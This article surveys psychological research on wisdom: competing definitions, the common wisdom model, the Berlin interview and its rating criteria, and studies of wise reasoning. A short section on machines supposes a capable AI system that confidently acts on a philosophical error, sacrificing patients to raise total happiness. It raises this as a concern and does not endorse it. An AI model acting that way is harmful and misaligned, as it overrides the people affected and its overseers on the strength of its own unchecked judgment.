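# Psychological research on wisdom and proposals for artificially wise machines

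## What do psychologists mean by wisdom, and why ask whether machines could have it?

Psychologists use "wisdom" to mean good judgement about hard problems of life that have no agreed method of solution. They long doubted that wisdom could be measured, but they have been trying since the 1980s, and the field now has a dozen or so definitions and several competing tests. A newer question is whether a machine could be wise. Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) lists the wisdom of artificial agents among the subjects that researchers have only begun to study.

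Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin gave people difficult life problems and asked them to think aloud about what matters and how one might respond. In one problem, which the psychologist Judith Glück describes in the textbook chapter *Wisdom*, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to leave her parents' house at once. Intelligence tests, by contrast, include questions such as which number comes next in the series 3, 6, 12, 24. Each number is double the last, so the answer is 48, and anyone can check it. The girl's case has no answer that can be checked this way. Participants aren't told why she wants to leave, and a violent father would call for a different response than a row about a phone. Her wishes and her parents' fears can't be measured on a common scale. And if she does leave, nobody will ever see how things would have turned out had she stayed.

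The contrast comes from wisdom's lack of an outside standard, not just from difficulty. Firefighting is messy and uncertain too, but *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) points out that people can agree on what it should achieve, which is to bring a fire under control safely and efficiently. Researchers can then work backwards from that result to the skills behind it. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020) remarks that one would seem to need a lot of wisdom to know what a wise solution to a truly complex problem is. An intelligence test needs an answer key, so its designers can only use problems that have one, which excludes most of what makes advising the girl hard. Glück and Weststrate think that wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence, but they doubt that having more than that makes anyone wiser.

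### Some terms

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as completing number series, tend to do well on others, such as defining words or rotating shapes in the head. General intelligence is the ability that scores on these tests have in common. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new abstract problems, such as finding the missing piece in a grid of unfamiliar patterns. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and vocabulary, such as knowing what "usury" means.

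Researchers measure how closely two sets of scores go together with a correlation, a number written *r* that runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Shoe size and reading ability correlate positively in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better. The square of *r* is the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that the two measures have in common. If a vocabulary test and a pattern test correlate at 0.5, scores on one account for 0.5² = 0.25, or a quarter, of the variance in the other. At 0.3 the share drops to 9%, and Glück and Weststrate report that even two tests of wisdom seldom correlate above 0.30 with each other.

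Metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A reader who notices that they haven't taken in the last page and rereads it is doing both. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Measuring calibration requires a tally of right and wrong answers, which the girl's case does not include.

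### Four definitions

The first researchers started from everyday ideas of wisdom rather than a theory. They asked people with no training in psychology to list what they associated with wisdom, merged the lists, and had new participants rate how typical each item was. In a 1980 study that Glück describes as a classic, Vivian Clayton and James Birren found that the items fell into three groups: one about knowledge and experience, one about introspection and intuition, and one about being understanding, gentle and peaceful. People asked for an example of a wise person often name Gandhi, Jesus, Martin Luther King or Mother Teresa. So the everyday idea of wisdom includes a good deal of compassion as well as intellect, and later definitions differ mainly in how much of each they keep.

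Baltes focused mostly on the intellectual side of wisdom. He defined it as expert knowledge about the fundamental issues of human life, an idea he took from research on expertise, in which psychologists compare chess experts with novices. On this view, some people spend years on questions such as how to live knowing that one will die, or how to combine closeness with independence, and become experts in those questions. Much of what they know is about how people differ and how uncertain life is. An expert faced with the girl's case would know a lot about teenagers and family quarrels, and also that her family may come from a culture with different values. Baltes's raters score answers for five such kinds of knowledge, and a person who has them will seldom just tell the girl what to do.

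Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist known for his work on intelligence, pays more attention to the solution than to the thinking behind it. In his balance theory, wisdom is practical intelligence (know-how about everyday situations, much of it hard to put into words) used for the common good. A wise solution balances a person's own interests with those of other people and the wider community, and the short term with the long term. It also balances three ways of responding to a situation: adapting to it, changing it, or leaving it. The girl could put up with the house rules, the family could change them, or she could leave. Sternberg would not call a clever scheme wise if it only got the girl or her parents what they wanted, because practical intelligence must serve the common good to count as wisdom.

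The sociologist Monika Ardelt objected that all this describes what wise people know or do and misses what they are like. She defines wisdom as a combination of three personal qualities: a deep wish to understand life, a willingness to look at things (oneself included) from many sides, and compassion for others. In her view, these qualities let a person acquire knowledge of life and then use it. Baltes held that wisdom is a body of knowledge and can exist outside any individual, in books or proverbs, whereas Ardelt holds that it comes only from working through difficulties in one's own life. On her account, the same sentence may be wisdom in one person and only book-learning in another.

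Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, built on the Berlin work but shifted the emphasis from knowledge to reasoning. To him, reasoning wisely about a conflict means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives, expecting change and seeking compromise. In the girl's case, it might mean admitting that one does not know why she wants to leave, asking how her mother sees the quarrel, allowing that everyone may feel differently in three months, and proposing that she spend a few weeks at an aunt's. Grossmann also stresses that the reasoning has to fit the situation, and that the same person reasons wisely in some situations and foolishly in others. He raises the possibility that wisdom belongs to a person's social surroundings as much as to the person.

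### The common model and its critics

In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle as many of these disputes as they could, guided by a survey of scientists in the field. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and several co-authors published the resulting common wisdom model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). They concluded that research on wisdom converges on the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving".

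The definition has two parts, perspectival metacognition and moral aims. Perspectival metacognition is the part of metacognition that weighs and combines different viewpoints, including one's own. Ordinary metacognition, such as rechecking a sum, improves performance on problems with a clear right answer. The perspectival kind is for problems where viewpoints partly conflict and nobody can simply mark them right or wrong, as Johnson, Karimi and colleagues explain in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026). When the University of Waterloo announced the model, it listed four perspectival habits: humility about one's own knowledge, adapting to context, engaging several viewpoints and trying to balance them. The moral aims it named were shared humanity, the common good and the pursuit of truth.

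Nine commentaries were published alongside the model. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) find two main complaints in the debate, that the model neglects emotion and that it is vague about what the moral part of wisdom consists of.

Much of *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) criticizes Grossmann and colleagues for being vague about morality. Grossmann and colleagues at first treat moral aims and perspectival metacognition as separate, so that someone with only the moral aims would do harm with good intentions, while someone with only the metacognition would be a skilled manipulator. Elsewhere in their paper, they sometimes say that moral aims drive metacognition and sometimes that metacognition has to come first. Lees and Young do not settle which view is right, and their criticism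 does not require it. Teachers of wisdom can concentrate on metacognition if good metacognition tends to produce moral aims, but not if the two are independent.

Their other objection concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Grossmann and colleagues deliberately left it out of perspectival metacognition, citing preliminary evidence that it is a distinct process. Lees and Young test this exclusion on an example from the original paper, in which a traveller carrying the rings for a friend's wedding can catch the train only by stealing a ticket from a distracted, wealthy-looking stranger. An unwise traveller considers only the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one sees that loyalty to the friend is also at stake. The wiser traveller might realise this by imagining the friend's disappointment or what an onlooker would do, or by remembering how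 people reacted to an earlier lapse, all of which involve thinking about other minds. The only alternative Lees and Young can find is that the traveller learned about loyalty from a book, which they find unlikely and too close to the rule-following that the example was meant to improve on.

By definition, considering another person's viewpoint seems to require supposing that the person has one. The evidence linking wisdom to understanding other people is weaker. Scores on questionnaires about wisdom and intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited) correlate with self-reported perspective-taking, but Lees and Young knew of no study that had directly tested whether people who score as wise read others more accurately.

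Kristjánsson and colleagues approach the moral question through Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any goal; it is admirable if the goal is good and unscrupulous if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom also includes an understanding of what a good life is, and on their account that understanding moves a person to act. They think the common model includes too little of this motivation. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020), a reply to the commentaries, kept both components and said more about what morality means in the model and how the two relate.

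### Having wisdom and being able to use it

Glück offers herself as a counterexample to the common model. She says that after more than twenty years in the field, she could answer a difficult life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and useless meetings, she yells and slams doors, or would like to. In her view, the model describes wise reasoning well but leaves out what people need to behave wisely, above all the ability to handle emotion. She suspects this is because the model draws on a survey of what most experts agree on, which omits whatever only some of them study. In an earlier survey, 30 wisdom experts rated possible ingredients of wisdom from 1 to 9, and they rated both empathy (8.3) and emotional regulation (8.0) highly. The top rating, 8.8, went to recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

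Two years later Glück and Weststrate proposed a model meant to fill the gap. In the model, an important, difficult, uncertain and upsetting situation puts a person into a state of mind, which also depends on three lasting traits: openness (a wish to understand, and interest in views unlike one's own), concern for others, and skill at regulating emotion. The state of mind then determines how much of their knowledge of life, metacognition and capacity for self-reflection people can actually use. In statistical terms, the traits moderate the effect of thinking on behaviour, making it stronger or weaker. Wise action requires both the traits and the thinking, so a calm and kind person who knows little about life will not act wisely, and neither will a knowledgeable person in a rage.

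The model is attractive because it explains why a person's wisdom varies from day to day. Knowledge of life does not change that quickly, so something must be affecting the person's access to it. Glück and Weststrate mention the excellent psychotherapist whose own life is in disarray. Similarly, an adviser who handles the fifteen-year-old's case well in a laboratory might do much worse if the girl were his daughter. Experiments offer some support, since people reason more wisely when they mentally step back from their own point of view.

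Other parts of the model have less evidence behind them. Glück and Weststrate chose its components partly by thought experiment, such as whether anyone would call a person wise who knew a lot about life but cared little for others. They acknowledge that no study has tested whether knowledge of life is related to wisdom. Empathic concern correlates with questionnaires in which people describe their own wisdom, but its correlation with the Berlin test was −0.01 in the one result they list. Empathy may matter only when a problem is real, as the model would suggest, or it may matter less than they think.

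### Why ask about machines?

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. Developers train such a model to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model writes by predicting the next word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text.

A language model's training text contains far more proverbs, advice and life stories than any person could read. If wisdom can exist in books, as Baltes thought, some of it may also exist in the model. On Ardelt's view, the model cannot have wisdom because it has no life of its own to learn from.

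The question matters beyond the quality of advice because a very capable AI system might make a philosophical error and confidently act on it. A philosophical error is a mistaken conclusion about what is valuable, right or rational that no experiment or proof readily exposes. For example, a system in charge of a health budget might decide that only total happiness counts, and that it may therefore sacrifice a few patients whenever that increases the total. An audit could catch a mistake in its arithmetic but would not show that the premise was false. Greater intelligence might not help, since it would also make the system better at carrying out its plan and answering objections, which is the cleverness Aristotle described. The habits in the common model look more promising, because a system that considers the limits of its knowledge and the patients' point of view has reason to hesitate before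 acting. But Lees and Young's manipulator has those habits too, and a well-meaning system could carefully consider every viewpoint and still reach the wrong conclusion.

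## How does the Berlin wisdom paradigm measure wisdom?

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, participants respond to problems like that of the girl who wants to leave home. Such problems have no answer key, so Paul Baltes and his Berlin colleagues described an ideal answer and trained raters to judge how close each participant came to it. The paradigm is a performance measure because raters score what a person says about a problem. In a self-report measure, people describe their own wisdom in a questionnaire.

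### The interview

Participants begin by practising thinking aloud, because many people fall silent when they concentrate. In the exercises from *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994), they multiply 24 by 36, name twenty animals, and count the left and right turns on their way to the laboratory. Someone who names six animals, pauses and names six more hasn't fully followed the instructions, because the interviewer wants to hear how they search for the names as well as the names themselves. Participants then plan a special dinner for eight or a move to another city, to get used to tasks with no correct answer.

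Participants then receive the main problem. One version reads "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away", followed by the question of what she, or anyone, should consider and do. In another, a friend calls to say he has decided to kill himself. In a third, a 60-year-old widow has just opened a business when she hears that her son is alone with two small children. The people are fictitious because Staudinger and colleagues wanted to measure participants' general knowledge of life, not how they apply it to themselves.

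The interviewer speaks only if the participant has been silent for ten seconds. In planning problems such as Joyce's, participants may ask for more information. The interviewer will not supply it, but asking can still help their score, because an ideal answer points out important missing information. Afterwards someone transcribes the recording word for word. The researchers count the words to check whether people score well just by talking longer.

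### The raters

The Berlin group recruited raters by advertising in newspapers for people who often gave advice and had experience judging texts. The raters did not know who had given which answer or what the researchers expected to find.

Raters begin their training by rating seven vehicles, from a bicycle to a semi-trailer, on how well they carry heavy cargo over a long distance. Most people rank the seven from worst to best. The trainer asks them to compare each vehicle with an ideal, such as a train or a ship, so the best vehicle on the list need not get the top mark. They then rate four fairy tales twice, once for quality and once for fantastic elements, and find that a story can score high on one and low on the other. The trainer also warns them against being lenient, avoiding the ends of the scale, letting one text affect their view of the next, and favouring people who resemble themselves.

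The raters then split into pairs. Each pair learns one of the five criteria and does not hear about the others until all the rating is over. The two raters discuss what an ideal answer would contain, then practise on sample answers until their scores match the project's own. In the study, they score each transcript from 1 (very little like the ideal) to 7 (very much like it). Each answer gets ten ratings, two per criterion, and their average is the participant's wisdom score. In *Wisdom*, their overview of the Berlin research, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) call an answer "wise" only if it rates highly on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each.

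Two raters of the same criterion agree only moderately. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave the test to 170 Austrians but, to save money, had students rate only 94 of the answers. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for lifespan contextualism. At a correlation of 0.47, the two sets of ratings share only 22% of their variance. Averaging them helps because their errors partly cancel out. By the standard formula, the mean of two ratings that correlate at *r* has a reliability of 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.47 and 0.84 for 0.72. For all ten ratings together, Glück and colleagues report a reliability of 0.85. They suspect that students rate less consistently than the middle-aged academics in earlier studies.

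Scores are also fairly stable. When the Berlin group retested adults within a year, the two sets of scores correlated between 0.65 and 0.94. So trained raters can apply a common standard, and a person's score is not mostly noise. But agreement between raters can't show whether the standard is the right one, because trainers keep training the raters until they reproduce the project's own scores.

### The five criteria

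Two of the criteria, factual and procedural knowledge, apply to any kind of expertise. A chess master, for instance, knows many positions and what to do in them.

**Factual knowledge** covers human nature, relationships, institutions and the way lives usually go. Raters look for breadth (themes the question did not mention) and depth. In the girl's case, this knowledge might include what the law allows, how long first loves tend to last, and what might make a teenager want to marry quickly.

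**Procedural knowledge** is knowing how to handle such a problem. A person who has it sets goals before choosing how to reach them, compares the costs and benefits of several options, and has a backup plan. They also know whom to involve and when advice is welcome.

The remaining criteria are meant to distinguish wisdom from other kinds of expertise. **Lifespan contextualism** means seeing a problem in the context of a person's age, their culture and historical period, and the events of their life. These contexts affect one another. For example, a girl's wish to marry at fifteen means something different where most girls marry young than where hardly any do, and its meaning changes again if she has just lost both parents.

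**Value relativism** is the recognition that other people have different values and goals, and that advice should start from theirs. Staudinger and colleagues also want an answer to recognise that a few values may hold for everyone, such as equal respect for the needs of men and women.

**Recognition and management of uncertainty** has two parts. A good answer acknowledges that nobody has all the facts or can predict the future, and it also shows how to decide anyway, for instance by postponing the decision until the available information is in or by reviewing it later.

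### Scoring two answers

Baltes and Staudinger printed shortened versions of a low-scoring and a high-scoring answer about the girl who wants to marry. The low-scoring speaker says that marriage at fifteen would be utterly wrong, that someone has to tell her it is impossible, and that supporting such a crazy idea would be irresponsible. The high-scoring speaker says that the problem looks easy, because marriage is not usually good for girls of fifteen, but that some cases are not average. The girl might be terminally ill, might have just lost her parents, or might live in another culture or period and have grown up with other values. The speaker adds that one has to think about how to talk to her and consider her emotional state.

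The scores below are illustrations based on the rules in the 1994 manual, since Baltes and Staudinger did not publish a score for each criterion.

| Criterion | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 1: adds nothing to the facts in the question | 5: brings in illness, bereavement, culture and emotion, but explores none of them in depth |
| Procedural knowledge | 1: offers a single course of action, which is to say no | 4: considers how to talk to her, but does not compare courses of action |
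| Lifespan contextualism | 1: mentions her age only as grounds for refusal | 5: considers her age, recent events in her life, and other cultures and periods, but says little about how they interact |
| Value relativism | 1: treats the speaker's own view as the only one | 6: allows that she may have grown up with different values |
| Uncertainty | 1: expresses no doubt about anything | 5: suggests several explanations, but not how to act without knowing which is true |
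| Average | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Even the strong answer would not count as wise on these scores, because only one is above 5. (The full transcript was longer and may have earned more.) The speaker could improve it by asking why the girl is in such a hurry, suggesting that she talk to someone she trusts, and comparing marriage now with a long engagement. Recommending an engagement would also help with uncertainty, because it is much easier to reverse than a marriage.

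Both speakers think marriage at fifteen is generally a bad idea. Their scores of 1 and 5 differ almost entirely because of how much else they considered before reaching that view.

### Who scores well?

Very few people get high scores. In the Austrian study, members of the public averaged 2.62, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.02. A score of 5 is therefore 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and requiring more than 5 on every criterion is stricter still.

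If wisdom is expertise, people who work on life problems should score higher. Two Berlin studies compared clinical psychologists with people of similar age and education in other professions. The psychologists scored higher, but their average was only 3.8, just under the midpoint of the scale. Because people with the right personality may choose to become psychologists, the Berlin group also measured intelligence and personality. Profession on its own accounted for 15% of the variance in scores, more than any other single predictor. Training and practice therefore probably contribute something, although the psychologists may have differed from the others in ways the group didn't measure.

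Clinical psychologists may also score well because other psychologists wrote the criteria and they know how to talk in the approved way. To check, the Berlin group tested people with a reputation for wisdom. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21, none of them psychologists and most of them older adults. These 21 did at least as well as the clinical psychologists overall, and better than every other group on the problem of the suicidal friend. This is good evidence that high scores don't reflect only professional bias. But the group was small, and its members were all distinguished and probably used to speaking in public, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the test detects wisdom in everyone else.

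Glück and colleagues looked for wise people by asking the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia for nominations on the radio and in newspapers. The 47 nominees who took part averaged 3.17, about half a standard deviation above the 47 members of the public whose answers the students rated. But 38% of the nominees had university degrees, against fewer than 9% of the comparison group, and they also had larger vocabularies. When the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary, the gap shrank and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so part of it may be due to education. Some nominators barely knew the person they had suggested, so a weak result need not count heavily against the test.

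Discussing a problem with someone seems to help much more than having a reputation for wisdom. Staudinger (2000) compared five settings that combined individual thought and interaction in different ways. The most helpful was a dialogue followed by time to reflect on it. In the Berlin experiment, participants discussed the problem with a partner, relative or friend they had brought, or held an imaginary conversation with someone of their choice. Their scores rose by close to one standard deviation if they had time to reflect afterwards. Imaginary conversations worked too, so the benefit can't come only from borrowing the other person's ideas. Older adults gained more from a real conversation than younger ones did, which is unusual in research on ageing.

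Baltes and Staudinger take the experiment to support their view that wisdom is a collective product and that individuals alone are only weak carriers of it. A simpler explanation is that people know more than they think to mention, and considering what a friend would say prompts them to say more. On either reading, the score someone gets by answering alone and immediately is a poor guide to the best they could do.

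Across four studies with 533 adults aged 20 to 89, average scores were flat from about 25 to 75, with tentative signs of a decline after that. Research with adolescents suggests that scores rise mainly between about 15 and 25. These studies compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people through life, so differences between generations could be hiding a rise or fall with age. Baltes and Staudinger saw some evidence that older people with favourable experience were over-represented among the top fifth of scorers, and predicted that the "world record" for wisdom might belong to someone in their sixties. The Austrian data do not support this, since the top quarter of scorers there were no older than the rest.

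### Is value relativism a virtue?

The first speaker in the example gets a 1 for refusing to consider that a fifteen-year-old girl might marry. Many people would say that this speaker is right, and that someone who becomes more tolerant of child marriage on hearing that it is customary somewhere has become less wise. They would object to raters rewarding that tolerance.

Staudinger and colleagues instruct raters to base their scores on the themes, reasons and options that a speaker discusses, not on the decision the speaker recommends. A speaker could hold that no one anywhere should marry at fifteen, explain why this is one of the few values that are not negotiable, then ask what marriage means to this girl and her family, and still score very well. On this reading, the first speaker's fault is a lack of curiosity, not firmness.

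This seems a fair defence of the criterion, but raters who ignore the recommendation cannot mark down a bad one. Someone could consider every context, respect everyone's values, admit every uncertainty, and conclude that the girl should marry next week. If the reasoning was rich enough, the rules would allow a score near 7 despite the philosophical error. The Berlin group could hardly have avoided this, because nobody has the correct answers needed to mark the conclusions.

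### Knowledge about wisdom, or wise people?

Monika Ardelt, who regards wisdom as a quality of persons, argued in a 2004 critique of the Berlin paradigm that an intelligent person may give a very wise answer about a fictitious stranger but act much less wisely when facing a similar problem themselves. If so, the interview tests what people know about wisdom rather than whether they are wise. She therefore wants performance tests to ask about difficulties in participants' own lives.

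Baltes could accept much of this description but deny that it is an objection. He held that wisdom is a body of knowledge, and if so, a test of wisdom should test knowledge. He and Staudinger also acknowledge that no single method covers everything that wisdom means. They usually call the answers "wisdom-related" and reserve "wise" for the very best.

Ardelt instead measures wisdom with a questionnaire, but Glück and colleagues point out that wise people are unlikely to declare themselves wise. Scores on the Berlin interview are harder to inflate, because participants do not know the criteria or even that wisdom is the subject. In an earlier experiment by Glück and Baltes, telling people to give a wise answer lowered some participants' scores. However, this protection only works on people who have not read the literature. Glück has remarked that she could produce a high-scoring answer and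 still slam doors at home, which illustrates Ardelt's point.

Glück and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on how closely the two are related. They also interviewed their participants about a serious conflict in their own past, and a separate group of raters judged how much wisdom each account showed. These ratings correlated with the Berlin scores at 0.22, so the two measures shared about 5% of their variance. Ardelt could reasonably cite this as support for her view. But the test is rough, because participants described the conflicts after the event and the raters gave each account a single overall score on a four-point scale.

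### The Bremen version

Staudinger came to share part of Ardelt's worry. She distinguishes general wisdom, which is about life and other people, from personal wisdom, which is about oneself. She thinks some people have plenty of general wisdom but little personal wisdom. In 2008 she and Charlotte Mickler published the Bremen wisdom paradigm to measure personal wisdom.

The interviewer asks participants how they typically behave as friends, what strengths and weaknesses they have as friends, how they deal with difficult situations in friendships, and why they think they act as they do. According to Glück, raters again work in pairs, using five criteria that roughly parallel the Berlin ones.

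- Self-knowledge takes the place of factual knowledge, and covers a person's own strengths, weaknesses and priorities.
- Heuristics of growth and self-regulation are ways of dealing with challenges and growing from them.
- Interrelating the self means seeing one's own behaviour in the light of one's relationships and situation.
- Self-relativism combines self-criticism with a healthy amount of self-esteem.
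- Tolerance of ambiguity is the ability to recognise and manage what one cannot know or control in one's own life.

Suppose a participant says she is always there for her friends. A rater scoring self-knowledge would want to hear when she isn't. If she adds that she tends to take over when a friend is in trouble, that she learned this as the eldest of five, and that she now tries to ask before helping, her answer gives the raters evidence on several criteria.

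People with high Bremen scores tend to be intelligent, mature and open to new experiences. The method asks about participants' own lives, as Ardelt demanded, but raters still hear about the friendships only from the participant. A person can describe her faults well without having done much to correct them.

### From advice to conduct

In 2000, Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged the gap between good advice and good conduct. Their only evidence that people who do well in the interview also manage their own lives better came from the study of people with a reputation for wisdom and some correlations with personality. They also did not know whether others seek advice from people who do well, or how those people behave when asked for it.

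None of the five criteria directly measures whether the speaker means well. The Berlin group had assumed that concern for others would show up in nearly all of them, but by 2000 Baltes and Staudinger feared that this was not explicit enough and considered adding a criterion for good intentions. It is hard to see how raters could judge intentions reliably from a transcript. Someone who wanted to push the girl into marriage for his own ends would also have good reason to find out about her family, her values and her state of mind, and could talk about all of them with great understanding.

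## How is wise reasoning measured, and why does it vary from one situation to another?

The Berlin interview asks people about a stranger's problem. Igor Grossmann has also studied how people reason about conflicts in their own lives. His group has found that the same person reasons quite differently from one conflict to the next, and often somewhat less wisely when the conflict is their own.

### Reading about a conflict

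In Grossmann's original task, participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups or individuals. An interviewer asks what they think will happen next, why they think so, and what should be done. Trained coders then score transcripts of the answers, much as the Berlin raters do. Asking for a forecast gives participants a chance to admit they can't tell how things will turn out.

The coders look for six habits of thought: considering other people's perspectives, expecting change, thinking flexibly (seeing that a conflict could turn out in several ways), seeking compromise, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and trying to resolve the conflict. Oakes, Brienza and colleagues explain in *Wise reasoning*, a handbook chapter from Grossmann's group, that the approach draws heavily on developmental psychologists' studies of mature thinking in adults.

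Oakes and colleagues give the example of a letter to an advice columnist. Around election time, the writer's husband shows political clips to visiting friends, who she thinks are too polite to object. She has asked him to stop and he refuses. Suppose a participant responds like this:

> He'll probably calm down once the election is over. I don't really know why he does it, though. Maybe his family argued about politics at every dinner, and showing people clips is how he makes them feel at home. Some of the friends may even like it. She could talk to him on a quiet evening and suggest one clip before dinner and no politics after that.

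The scores below follow the coding rules that Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) used in *Training for Wisdom*. A theme gets 1 for no mention in the answer, 2 for one brief mention, 3 for several brief mentions, 4 for one in-depth mention, and 5 for two or more in-depth mentions. Their study had no separate theme for flexibility, but the table scores it by the same rules.

| Theme | Score | Reason |
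|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4 | Explores the husband's motives and briefly mentions the friends |
| Change | 2 | Expects him to calm down after the election |
| Flexibility | 1 | Predicts only one course of events |
| Compromise | 2 | Suggests one clip before dinner |
| Limits of knowledge | 2 | Admits not knowing why he does it |
| Resolution | 2 | Suggests a talk on a quiet evening |
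| Average | 2.2 | |

Scores in the 2021 study were mostly near the bottom of the scale, so even a sensible answer could average 2.2. The participant could most easily have gained points by saying what might happen if the husband did not calm down.

Counting mentions is easier but cruder than judging how close an answer comes to an ideal. The two coders agreed closely on every theme, but someone who has learned to say "of course, I can't know everything" gets a 2 whether or not the thought affects the rest of the answer. As in the Berlin studies, the coders do not score the conclusion, so a participant who thought the wife should put up with the clips permanently could score just as well.

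Scores on the task suggest that people's surroundings matter. Younger and middle-aged adults from the Tokyo area scored higher than Americans of the same age from the Midwest, even when the researchers controlled for cognitive abilities and the length of the answers. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) found that Americans of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts between individuals. Differences in fluid and crystallised intelligence did not explain the result. People with less money may reason more wisely about these conflicts because they rely more on those around them and so have more reason to learn how to get along. For conflicts between groups in society, however, education made little difference, which would not be expected if wise reasoning were a general ability.

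### One remembered conflict

Coding interviews is slow and expensive, and a manual written for one conflict may not fit another. Questionnaires are cheap, but they usually ask people to describe themselves in general. One item in Ardelt's questionnaire reads "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". Someone who agrees might be thinking of a single recent event or of no particular occasion. Most people would also like the statement to be true of them, which could bias their answers.

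Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, proposed asking about one concrete event instead. Their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) first has people recall a recent conflict with someone they know. They answer questions about what they were doing, who was involved, and what they thought and felt. Survey researchers recommend this step because rebuilding the details of an episode helps people remember it accurately. Only then do respondents rate 21 statements about how they dealt with the conflict, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, a study that used the scale, gives an example for each of its five aspects:

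- others' perspectives: "Tried to communicate with the other person what we might have in common"
- change and multiple outcomes: "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved"
- limits of knowledge: "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect"
- compromise and resolution: "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation"
- an outsider's viewpoint: "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation"

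Brienza and colleagues tested the SWIS on 4,463 people. Scores were unrelated to several biases, or slightly lower in people who showed more of them. The biases included self-deception and the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in others but not in oneself. General wisdom questionnaires did worse on this test. On the SWIS, men also reported wiser reasoning when the other person in the conflict was a woman, an effect of the situation that a general questionnaire would have missed.

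The SWIS still relies on self-report, though. A woman who spent an argument rehearsing her own case may sincerely remember weighing both sides, and no coder checks her account. The scale's items on taking an outsider's viewpoint also cause a problem for experiments. If researchers teach people to step back from a conflict and then use the SWIS to measure whether they have become wiser, some of the improvement may only show that people report following the instructions.

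### Solomon's paradox

King Solomon was famous for his good advice but handled his own affairs so badly that he contributed to his kingdom's downfall. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether people in general reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own.

Their first experiment involved 104 students at the University of Michigan, all in relationships. About half imagined that their partner had admitted to having sex with one of their close friends. The others imagined the same thing happening to a friend. The students thought for a few minutes about how the relationship would develop, then rated how important it was to learn more about the circumstances and to seek a compromise, and how much they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed the outcomes they could foresee, and judges counted them. Students who thought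 about a friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who thought about themselves. The assigned scenario accounted for 25% of the variance in scores.

The second experiment, with 120 students, tested a possible remedy called self-distancing, thinking about one's own experience as an outside observer would. Some students used "I" and asked themselves "Why am I feeling this way?" Others used a name and "he" or "she". Students thinking about a friend also received one of these two instructions, so some of them took the friend's perspective and used "I". Frank and MacDonald (2018) later re-analysed the data and, with the researchers' help, reproduced the main result. The approximate average scores are given below in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

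| | Using "I" | Using a name and "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Own partner unfaithful | −0.58 | 0.15 |
| Friend's partner unfaithful | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Only the students who thought about their own partner in the first person scored noticeably lower. Those who used their own name scored almost as high as the students who thought about a friend.

Grossmann and Kross then recruited 469 American adults online, 267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80. They changed the scenario from infidelity to a betrayal of trust involving a friend or relative, which they expected to mean more to older people. Both main results held up but were weaker. The gap between reasoning about other people's problems and reasoning about one's own accounted for 5% of the variance, compared with 12% in the second experiment, and self-distancing accounted for 1.5%, compared with 6%. Older and younger adults reasoned equally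 wisely and had equally large gaps. In earlier research, older people had reasoned more wisely than younger ones about strangers' conflicts, but that advantage did not extend to their own problems or those of people close to them.

The paper's subtitle says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap, which is a stronger claim than the data support. In the last experiment a small gap remained, just short of statistical significance. When Grossmann and Kross pooled the second and third experiments, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes both no gap and a gap as large as the one in the first experiment.

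It is also debatable whether the gap is always a failing. A person whose partner has been unfaithful already knows a lot about the relationship, and may reasonably feel less need for further information than a friend would. If she decided long ago that she would leave an unfaithful partner, listing a single outcome is an accurate forecast. And it's not obvious that she should favor compromise as strongly as she would for a friend. The questions can't show whether she answers this way because she is too upset to think or because she has thought about it before.

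In their second and third experiments, Grossmann and Kross also asked participants how certain they were of their answers and counted less certainty as wiser. In the third experiment, lower certainty was either unrelated or slightly negatively related to the other measures of wise reasoning, so they dropped the item. People who said they wanted more information were not noticeably less sure of their answers.

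### Weaker results

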